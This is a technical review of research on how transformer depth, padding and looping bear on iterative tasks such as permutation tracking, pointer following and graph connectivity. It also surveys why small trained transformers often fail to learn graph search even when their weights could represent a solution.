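Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether trained models need as much depth as the theory predicts. They trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on a version of the cup game. Each token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and at every position the model had to give the combined rearrangement so far. One series of models had a fixed width of 512 and depths from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. The other had a fixed depth of 6 layers and widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

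They ran each setting three to eight times and recorded the furthest position at which the best run had at least 95% accuracy. The models could not learn from long sequences directly, so training began with sequences of length 2 and repeatedly doubled the length, up to a maximum of 128 in some runs and 512 in others.

For depth $d$, width $w$ and the longest length $n$ that a model handled, the fitted lines were:

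- $d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$, with $r^2 = 0.93$, when depth varied
- $n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$, with $r^2 = 0.98$, when width varied

Adding about five layers doubled the length, whereas doubling the width added only about seven tokens. On these lines, increasing the depth from 6 to 24 layers raises the length from 23 tokens to 313, and increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raises it from 9 to 30.

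Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction with separate weights for each layer. But the trained models handled much longer inputs than that construction, which is guaranteed to work only up to 16 tokens with 24 layers. The models probably found a procedure that needs fewer layers in total, although they only had to be right 95% of the time. They still fell far short of the more than 16 million tokens that 24 layers would allow at one layer per doubling.

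The results support the prediction that depth helps much more than width on this task. They are weaker evidence for the exact logarithmic relationship between depth and length, because they cover only seven depths, and over that range length growing roughly as the square of depth would look similar.

### Layers as rounds of communication

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) explains the power of added layers by comparing transformers with computing clusters. In the standard model of a cluster, called Massively Parallel Computation, no machine has enough memory for the whole input. In each round, every machine can perform any computation on the data in its own memory and then exchanges messages with the others, sending and receiving no more than its memory can hold.

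Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with $R + 1$ layers can carry out any deterministic procedure in which machines compute and exchange messages for $R$ rounds. Attention delivers the messages, and the computation at each position does the work of one machine. In their construction, vector size grows with about the fourth power of a machine's memory, so the construction is useful only for machines with very little memory. The published version of their paper cites later work that removes most of this restriction.

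Conversely, a cluster can simulate $L$ layers in a number of rounds proportional to $L$, if the transformer's total width is well below the input length. Each token has its own machine, each pair of tokens has a machine that computes its attention score, and other machines pass the results along.

Algorithms for clusters can therefore be converted into transformers, and limits on clusters also apply to transformers. A known cluster algorithm finds the connected components of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two connected nodes. A transformer can do the same with a number of layers proportional to $\log D$, and it doesn't need a padding token for every triple of nodes.

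The matching lower bound depends on the conjecture that a cluster needs logarithmically many rounds to tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size. This one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is plausible because every node has two neighbours in both cases, so the graphs look the same until information has travelled a long way around them. Connectivity and several other graph problems, such as detecting cycles, are also equivalent up to a constant number of rounds, so a faster method for one would speed up all of them.

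*Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique*, from December 2025, still treats the statement as a conjecture. It also gives an equivalent conjecture, that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory cannot be solved by a cluster in fewer than logarithmically many rounds.

### Following pointers through a text

Sanford and colleagues tested the doubling trick on a task they call $k$-hop induction heads. In the sequence "a d b a c b d c a b", the last letter is b. The previous b is followed by d, so the one-hop answer is d. The d before that one is followed by b, so the two-hop answer is b. They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with vectors of constant size. Six layers are therefore enough for 16 hops. The first links each letter to the letter before it, the second makes the first hop, and the other four each double the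 number of hops.

They trained small transformers with two to six layers on random sequences of about 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The number of hops varied at random from 0 to 16, and each of the 100,000 training steps used 32 new sequences. Two layers learned one hop, three learned up to two, four learned up to four, five learned up to eight, and six learned up to sixteen. The number of hops doubled with each added layer, as in the construction, but the construction can do more hops at the same depth, with 3 for three layers, 7 for four and 15 for five.

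Doubling the width helped about as much as adding a layer but added many more parameters. The model with six narrow layers had 1.2 million parameters, and the one with five wide layers had 4.0 million. Width may also have helped more here than it would in general. Even the narrow models had vectors with 128 entries, more than the number of letters in a sequence, so one position could hold information about the whole input.

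The models' attention patterns looked much like those in the construction. In a six-layer model solving a 16-hop problem, one head in the first layer attended from each letter to the one before it. Heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, whereas the construction uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The model seems to have combined hops without doubling the distance at every layer. A four-layer model, which got 61% of the letters wrong on 16 hops, had no clear pattern in its deeper layers.

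Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer models never learned three chained lookups, but they were trained differently. Sanford and colleagues gave their models far more data, an answer to predict at every position, and a mixture of easy and hard problems. The mixture may be essential. Wang and colleagues proved that, for their own permutation task, a broad class of learning methods needs data or running time exponential in $k$ when the training data contains only the longest chains. When the data also includes shorter chains, gradient descent can learn the task with polynomially many examples.

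Some other architectures can't use the trick efficiently. Sanford and colleagues proved that, on sequences of length $N$, a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or vectors whose size grows at least as fast as $N/k^6$. They proved similar limits for several replacements for attention that use less compute. These proofs are based on how much information has to pass between parts of the input, so the refutation of SETH doesn't affect them.

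### Where doubling stops helping

Padding and looping can be combined. The class TC$^d$ is defined like TC$^0$, except that circuit depth may grow with $(\log n)^d$. In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for $d \geq 1$, transformers with polynomial padding that repeat a block about $(\log n)^d$ times solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$.

The proof extends the model's power in stages. Padding alone lets the model compute everything in TC0, which is enough to translate one problem into another. With logarithmically many loops, it can also solve connectivity, and therefore everything in NL. It can then write out the circuit for its input length, because uniformity means that a program with logarithmic memory can construct that circuit. The remaining loops evaluate the circuit.

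These results assumed averaging hard attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extended them to softmax attention, provided the sharpness of the softmax may depend on the input length. It also found that extra width makes no difference once each position has enough bits to identify it. With constant precision, though, the same loops give only AC$^d$, the version without majority gates.

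Together, the classes TC$^d$ make up NC, the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows as a power of $\log n$. Many problems in P are probably outside NC, including computing the output of an arbitrary circuit given as input. Unless NC equals P, this problem has no shortcut like doubling, and a transformer that repeats its layers only $(\log n)^d$ times can't solve it for every input length.

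Even on simple tasks, an added layer may give much less than a doubling. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, a transformer with $k$ layers can recognize strings with $k + 2$ alternating blocks of letters but not $k + 3$, so each layer adds a single block. Trained models closely followed this prediction. The doubling trick depends on exact lookups, but the transformers in this theory can only count over earlier positions.

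### Shallow solutions for automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that every finite automaton has an exact solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length. They call such a solution a shortcut. Merging updates in pairs gives every automaton a shortcut of logarithmic depth, although Merrill and Sabharwal later pointed out that this construction needs a simplified transformer and different weights for each input length.

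For soluble automata, the depth doesn't have to grow with the input. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any such automaton can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can reset, and a single layer can simulate each part. The number of layers and especially the width can still be very large if the automaton has many states.

Some automata have much simpler solutions. One example is a robot that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers are enough to track its position for any number of cells. They find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up its moves since then.

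Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of length 100 and giving the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complicated automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued. In models trained on the robot task, they found attention heads that located the most recent wall, as in the two-layer solution.

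The detailed feedback probably helped. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states on the five-object task, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still learned the task. The feedback may also be one reason these transformers learned parity while those of Altabaa and colleagues did not.

The transformers' learned solutions generalized poorly. On parity, the training sequences averaged half 1s, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from half. Accuracy was lowest for counts of 1s that were rare in training. This suggests that the models counted the 1s and then used a learned table to look up whether the count was odd or even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position codes during training helped but did not solve the problem. The LSTM remained perfect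 in all these tests.

Depth alone does not reliably predict which automata transformers can extend to longer inputs. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on several tasks even within AC0. Whether a C-RASP program could express the task predicted success much better. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) concludes that neither AC0 nor TC0 matches the set of tasks on which transformers generalize.

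### Correct answers without the usual steps

A transformer can solve an iterative problem exactly without passing through the states that a step-by-step procedure would produce. In the chain of 17 nodes, the position for A holds B, C, E, I and finally Q, but never the other eleven nodes. A probe at that position would not find the node five steps from A, even though the procedure is correct. Missing intermediate states are therefore not evidence that a model relies on a heuristic.

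The doubling trick is an iterative algorithm because it repeats the same update, but it needs fewer repetitions than advancing one step at a time. Its errors begin at a sharp limit, when an input needs more repetitions than the layers can perform, whereas a heuristic can fail on unusual inputs of any length.

Liu and colleagues' parity models had a different problem. Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd works at any input length, but the models seem to have learned the second step only for totals that were common in training.

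## Can transformers be trained to search a graph?

Transformers with only six layers can learn to search small graphs almost perfectly, even when the search requires looking 20 steps ahead. But success depends heavily on the training data, and training fails more often as the graphs grow. These results come from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers on hundreds of millions of artificial graphs.

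### Choosing the next node

Each problem lists the one-way edges of a graph without cycles, followed by a start node and a goal node. The model must name the next node on a path to the goal. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. Node 8 leads to 3 and 4, but only 3 leads to 6, so the answer is 3.

The task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof search. If each node is a statement and each edge is an if-then rule, the next node is the next step in a proof. When Saparov and colleagues wrote the graphs as statements and rules in English, training went much the same way.

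They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to choose the right next node. The model can stop searching once it reaches the goal or has followed every wrong branch to its end. If $P$ is the path to the goal and the $S_i$ are the other paths out of the start node, the lookahead is $\min(|P|, \max_i |S_i|)$. In the example, both lengths are 2. If only one edge leaves the start node, the model doesn't need to search, however far away the goal is.

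### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs:

- **Naïve:** They put the nodes in a row and added random edges pointing to the right. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never more than 6.
- **Star:** Several chains of equal length lead out of the start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The number and length of the chains vary.
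- **Balanced:** Every lookahead is equally common. The graphs begin as several long chains, to which the generator adds a chain leading into the start node and extra nodes with random edges. Without these additions, a model could exploit simple patterns, such as the start being the only node with no incoming edge.

The models had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to every other. They trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes per graph. The table gives their accuracy on new graphs, in percent.

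| Training graphs | Naïve | Star | Balanced, lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on naïve graphs got 99% on new graphs of the same kind, but only 26% at lookahead 5. An ordinary test set would have contained too few hard problems to reveal this failure. From lookahead 14 on, a graph with 41 nodes has room for only two branches of the required length, so guessing gives about 50%, and the model's higher scores at long lookaheads don't show that it searches better there.

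The last row shows whether the model can search further than it did in training. Accuracy stayed high at lookaheads 13 and 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and to about chance from 17 on.

### How the models search

To test whether the successful models were really searching, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer. For each important weight, they replaced node numbers or erased position codes in the input to see what information the weight depended on. Finally, they kept only the operations they could link in an unbroken sequence from the input to the answer.

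The procedure they found, which they call path-merging, is a version of the doubling trick for graphs with branches. Each node's position stores a set of nodes that the node can reach. In every layer, the position copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. If node 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, then node 1's set gains 5. The distance each set covers can double with every layer. The search can also run backwards, with each position storing nodes that can reach its own node.

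Storing a set of nodes in each vector avoids the separate padding token that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity uses for every triple of nodes, but each vector has to be wide enough to hold a whole set. The input format may have made this easier because it gave every node number its own entry in the vector, so adding two vectors marks the nodes in either set.

In the model trained on all lookaheads, path-merging accounted for 92% to 99% of examples at every lookahead tested, compared with at most 5% in an untrained model. An example counted if a sequence of merges had brought information about every node on the correct path into the final position.

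This test doesn't show that the model uses the information correctly. At lookahead 5, the model trained on naïve graphs passed the test in 88% of examples but answered only 26% correctly. Saparov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging.

Even in the successful models, only 65% to 86% of merges combined the largest sets available, so the sets didn't double in size as fast as they could have. Six layers were more than enough for the graphs in training, so training didn't push the models to merge efficiently. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the model trained up to lookahead 12 couldn't handle much larger lookaheads.

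### Larger graphs and larger models

The next experiments fixed the model at eight layers and increased the maximum graph size to about 50 nodes. Each size had 14 runs with different random starting weights and 236 million balanced examples. A run counted as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. The share of successful runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew.

Larger models didn't clearly help. Saparov and colleagues trained models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no visible relationship to how much training was needed to get past the plateau and solve the task. Models closer to ordinary language models, with learned embeddings and attention only to earlier positions, had the same difficulty.

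A lack of layers can't explain these failures, because eight layers are more than enough for 50 nodes if the reach of the search doubles with each layer. More layers might still make the procedure easier to learn, but these experiments didn't test that, since they enlarged the models by making them wider. They also kept a single attention head per layer, so each position could gather information in only one way at a time.

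The amount of training also matters. The earlier six-layer model learned graphs with up to 41 nodes when trained on almost four times as many examples. It received roughly as many weight updates (about 860,000 versus 920,000), but each update used 1,024 examples instead of 256. The results therefore show that learning gets harder as graphs grow, but they don't establish a limit on the size of graph a transformer can learn.

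*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also found only a limited benefit from model size. Transformers learned connectivity well on low-dimensional grids but did poorly on high-dimensional grids and on graphs made of many separate chains. In these harder cases, increasing the graph size helped more than increasing the model size.

### Writing the search down

A model that writes down its search needs to do less in each forward pass. Saparov and colleagues tried two ways of writing the search down. In both, they trained the model to predict the next entry from a graph and a partial record of the search.

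The first was depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks to the most recent unexplored branch. Models with three layers learned this at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes, which supports the idea that written search needs only a constant number of layers. But larger graphs took more training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

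Backtracking was particularly difficult. A seven-layer model chose the right node 84% of the time when it had to backtrack by one step, but only 15% of the time when it had to backtrack by 15 steps. Inserting blank tokens at random places in the training records raised accuracy for 15 steps to 87%, but did not help with larger graphs.

The other method, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one of those neighbours. Four-layer models still struggled as graphs grew, and models with up to 40.3 million parameters did no better. They were good at selecting a node but bad at naming its neighbour in a large graph. This is surprising because naming the neighbour only requires finding an edge and checking that its endpoint isn't already in the record.

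### A failure on a simpler graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) had reported a complete failure on a problem that looks easier. Its path-star graphs have several arms of equal length, and the model has to write out the whole path from the centre to the end of one arm. Suppose the arms are 7–3–9–1 and 7–5–2–8, and the goal is 8. A simple method is to work backwards from 8. Only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5, so the path is 7, 5, 2, 8.

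After training on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape, a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent model called Mamba all reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the correct arm only about as often as random guessing would.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token training for showing the model the correct preceding nodes while it learns to predict each node. Once the model has seen 5, it can find 2 by looking up a single edge, and then 8 in the same way. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. After the model learns the shortcut, only the first node after the centre still requires a search.

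That one node gives very little guidance, because the model has to chain several lookups to predict it, and a single wrong lookup makes the prediction wrong. With $c$ candidate operations at each of $l$ steps, there are $c^l$ possible chains, and under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions only the right one improves the prediction. With ten candidates and five steps, that is one chain in 100,000.

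Several tests supported this account. Given a random first node, the trained models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it contained the goal. When the earlier nodes of the answer were hidden during training, some models learned the easier graphs, but most couldn't fit even the training data. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when asked for the path in reverse. The transformer could therefore represent and learn the individual lookups, but ordinary training did not lead it to chain them.

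### Making the star learnable

Later work has confirmed the failure but disputed its cause. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million fresh graphs, so they couldn't simply memorize a fixed training set. The original task still failed, even with two arms and nine nodes in total. But several small changes made it learnable, at least on small graphs:

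- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer
- training the model to rank all the upcoming nodes instead of predicting only the next one
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars
- naming a random node on the correct arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two changes are the most informative because they leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available, so the model can still predict every later node by looking up one edge. They add easier problems instead. If the goal is only two steps from the centre, the model can learn a short chain of lookups and then extend it. Frydenlund concludes that training must include such subproblems and that blocking the cheat is unnecessary.

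Another experiment suggests that the hard part is following an arm from one end to the other, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund asked models to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. Making this list requires no choice between arms. The models could identify the two groups of nodes and sort one of them, but usually couldn't match each first node to its last node. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

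Random goals worked much less well under the original conditions, where the training set was fixed, the pool of node numbers was larger and the question came after the graph. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. An earlier reply, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had shown that a standard transformer can represent a solution, so these were all failures to learn one.

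Other training objectives can help too. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on stars with two arms. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted several tokens at once failed on larger stars, with five arms of length five, while one that learned the order of upcoming tokens solved them. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports almost perfect accuracy on stars of this size for diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order, although their training was unstable.

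Next-token training fails on path-star graphs in their original form, but this doesn't rule out using it to teach search. Saparov and colleagues' models succeeded on stars because their training included short chains as well as long ones, and because they had to name only the next node, which left no later nodes on which to learn the shortcut. However, none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous, which resembles the difficulty with larger balanced graphs.

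### Training at a single depth

If learning to search depends on easy problems, removing them should make search much harder to learn, even without the Clever Hans cheat. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this on star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*. They asked each model only for the first node and trained it on arms of a single length.

An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to search three steps ahead but not four. More layers, wider vectors and more heads didn't help. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model learned to search 20 steps ahead after training on a mixture of lookaheads. The models also differed in other ways, including whether positions could attend to later ones, but the size of the gap suggests that the mixture caused most of it.

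The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to output any neighbour of the centre, a heuristic as accurate as guessing an arm. It then either learned the full procedure and reached perfect accuracy, or memorized the training graphs. On graphs with longer arms, it always memorized the training graphs.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained language models in this way. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o are far larger, but their main advantage was that they could handle more arms. They learned to search five steps ahead, but training directly on arms of six or more steps failed. Models trained on shorter arms still did better than guessing on arms of up to eight steps, so they had the capacity to search further than they learned to when trained directly on longer arms.

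These results weaken the objection that Saparov and colleagues' models were too small or had too few heads. But they don't rule it out for balanced graphs, where extra heads and layers might help a model separate many overlapping branches.

The lack of a curriculum is a more serious limitation. Balanced training already includes easy problems, and Xu and colleagues call it an implicit curriculum, but it mixes all difficulties from the start. Saparov and colleagues suggest a curriculum as future work. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a curriculum of trees one level deep, then two, can be enough for a transformer to learn a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees.

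### Graph search in current language models

Saparov and colleagues predicted that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they said much larger models might learn to solve it, or that curricula or looped transformers might help.

The prediction has held up fairly well for search inside a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt, did better than guessing on star graphs seven steps deep but not on deeper ones. The model was not trained on the task, so this result may understate what it could learn.

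Language models that write out their search can handle much larger graphs than the small models' results suggested. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), including Saparov, gave language models graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and asked for the full path. Accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when the start node had many branches. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 201 nodes, far more than Saparov and colleagues' small models had learned to handle. The models trained to reason, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o, which had no such training.

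At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the full o3 model solved only 10% of problems with two branches and none with more than two. When Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the graphs into proofs written in English, reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, even though they only had to give the next step.

The models rarely ran out of space to write. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's attempts in which it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15, R1 had overlooked a necessary edge partway through the search, and in the other 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. It usually searched correctly after the mistake, but in the wrong part of the graph. On graphs that were a single chain, all the models did almost perfectly if the edges were listed in order, but failed on long chains if the edges were shuffled. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding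 the right edge in a long list, as it was for the small models trained on selection-inference.

Newer models can search very long lists of edges. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a benchmark that includes breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward one step at a time. The model scored 91.1 out of 100 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of up to a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. These scores aren't directly comparable with the lookahead results, because a long list of edges doesn't necessarily require a deep search.

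Models can still do poorly when they reason only briefly. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark based on real-world graphs, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort correctly answered 73% of questions about how many nodes were reachable. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 60% of these correctly, and 63% of yes-or-no questions about whether one node could reach another.

Saparov and colleagues' prediction was too pessimistic if it covers models that write down their search, as some did in their experiments. It isn't strictly refuted, because the best models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, and they don't reliably search graphs of every size. But experiments with at most 60 million parameters and no curriculum were a weak basis for predicting what much larger models would learn.

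## Why does training miss an algorithm that the weights could hold?

Transformers often fail to learn an algorithm even when they have enough layers to run it. Researchers have traced such failures to the training data, the lack of any reward for a partly correct solution, the shape of the loss around the right weights, and training that stalls after the model learns the easy parts of a task. These explanations overlap but suggest different remedies.

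### Pattern matching instead of composition

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to computations from the training data, without learning the general procedure. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Without extra training, ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time.

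Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems made it almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training for sixty passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not improve its accuracy on the larger problems.

Two observations suggested that the models were matching patterns. The partial computations behind correct answers occurred more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. And when a model wrote out its steps for multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of its correct answers followed work with at least one wrong step, which suggests that it had recalled the answer. The first observation is weaker evidence, because computations with small numbers may be both more common and easier. Dziri and colleagues also had no access to the models' internals.

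Researchers could predict which digits of a product a model would get right without doing the whole multiplication. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit largely follows from their first digits. The models learned these regularities.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never recovers, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds 90% of the time, so the conclusion depends on an error rate that training can reduce. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that later reasoning models searched graphs with lookaheads of around 100.

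Researchers have since found real procedures inside small transformers, such as the merging of updates in Li and colleagues' models and path-merging in Saparov and colleagues' models. The architecture therefore does not make pattern matching inevitable, and the remaining question is why some training runs produce it.

### Graphs beyond a model's reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed answer for one task. The model receives a table of the edges in an undirected graph and must decide whether a path joins each pair of nodes. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present.

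After training on a billion of these graphs, a standard two-layer transformer got every pair right on nearly all new graphs of the same kind, but almost never did so on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. It also failed on pairs of cliques, groups in which every node is joined to every other. One wrong pair is enough to fail a graph, so most of its individual answers could still have been right.

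Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer to check whether two layers were too few. It appends each layer's result to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them, and sets negative attention scores to zero instead of using a softmax.

Each node starts with a list of itself and its neighbours. With suitable weights, two nodes attend to each other if their lists overlap, which happens when they are at most two steps apart. Each node then adds the lists of the nodes it attends to, which extend one step beyond those nodes, so one layer increases the reach from one step to three. In the next layer, lists that reach three steps overlap at distances of up to six, and the reach becomes nine. After $L$ layers, the reach is $3^L$ steps.

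We can write the same procedure with matrices. Let $A$ have a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for every node paired with itself. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most $k$ steps apart. The first layer turns $A$ into $A^3$.

Ye and colleagues proved that $3^L$ is an exact limit when no weight is negative. The limit applies to a graph's diameter, the longest distance between any two nodes that a path joins. On large enough graphs, every such model fails for some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$. The proof has two cases:

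- If the model ever links two unconnected nodes, later layers can't cancel the mistake, because they have no negative weights. The same mistake then also occurs in some graph of the required diameter.
- If it never makes such a mistake, information travels at most $3^L$ steps.

Trained models matched this limit even when their weights could be negative. Models with two and three layers were over 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, but unreliable beyond that.

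Two layers are just enough for a ten-node chain, whose ends are nine steps apart, so the model's failure on chains must come from what it learned.

Node names are arbitrary, so renaming the nodes shouldn't change the computation. Ye and colleagues proved that, if every layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, its weight matrix has the form

$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix filled with 1s, and training sets the small matrices $P$ and $Q$. The symbol $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second, multiplied by that entry. The part with $I$ compares two nodes' lists entry by entry, which multiplies adjacency matrices. The part with $J$ adds up each list before comparing, which discards the information about which nodes are on the list. In the first layer, it bases two nodes' score on the product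 of their list lengths, and therefore on how many neighbours they have.

On the two chains, every inner node's list has three entries, itself and its two neighbours. The degree-counting part therefore gives any two inner nodes a score proportional to $3 \times 3 = 9$, whether or not they are in the same chain. On random graphs, however, a high score is good evidence of a path, because nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large connected piece.

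Early in training, the matrix-multiplying and degree-counting parts both grow, because both raise the scores of connected pairs. After that, the outcome depends on the training graphs. Graphs within the model's reach that have separate pieces weaken the degree-counting part, because it wrongly links nodes in different pieces. Connected graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ strengthen it, because the matrix-multiplying part gives their most distant pairs a score of zero and only degree-counting can mark those pairs as connected.

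This suggests training only on graphs that the model can handle. When Ye and colleagues trained the same standard transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it solved the two chains and generalized to the pairs of cliques. Including a few graphs with larger diameters did no harm. In the simplified model, performance on chains stayed perfect as long as the matrix-multiplying part accounted for more than about 90% of the weights' total squared size.

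The theory doesn't fully explain what happens in deeper models. A three-layer model can reach 27 steps, and no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so every training graph is within reach. Yet adding layers did not fix the failures on chains and cliques. A likely reason is that training also needs graphs with diameters close to the model's limit. One-layer models, which can reach three steps, did not generalize to longer chains when the training graphs had a diameter of at most two. The training data therefore have to match the model's depth quite closely, which would be difficult with ordinary text.

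### No reward for a partial solution

Counting degrees doesn't help when every node has the same number of edges, but transformers struggle with such graphs too. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) used graphs that were either one cycle of $2n$ nodes or two cycles of $n$. The model had to decide whether a path joined two given nodes. In the single-cycle graphs, these nodes were always opposite each other.

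With $n = 4$, the graph is either an octagon or two squares. Any three edges look the same in both cases, because a closed square has four. In general, any $n - 1$ edges carry no information about the answer. A model that has learned to combine a few edges still does no better than guessing, so training doesn't reinforce this partial progress.

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. The amount of training needed seemed to grow exponentially with $n$. The smallest model failed at $n = 7$ (14 nodes) and above, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new graphs each. By contrast, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps on graphs with 24 nodes and 24 random edges. On those graphs, it seems to have relied on node degrees, like the models of Ye and colleagues.

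The globality degree measures this kind of difficulty. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give a usable amount of information about the answer. The amount is usable if it shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. For the cycle task, the globality degree is at least $n$.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a randomly initialized transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant with one large cycle or three small ones. The proof covers transformers of any polynomial size, including ones with more than enough layers to represent the solution. It assumes random position codes, and they note that position codes that single out the relevant tokens could make some of these tasks learnable.

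A transformer with about $\log_2 k$ layers can represent the solution to the permutation task of Wang and colleagues, which alternates $k$ permutations from the input with $k$ hidden ones, but training faces a similar barrier. When the model trains only on the full task, learning some of the hidden permutations barely reduces its loss.

Suppose a model applies ten hidden permutations in sequence to five objects, and its version of each permutation is right for only two of the five. Each flawed permutation cuts the model's advantage over guessing to a quarter of what it was. After all ten, the model is right 20.00008% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If it then learns one of the ten perfectly, its accuracy rises to only 20.0003%. Distinguishing 20.00008% from chance takes hundreds of billions of examples.

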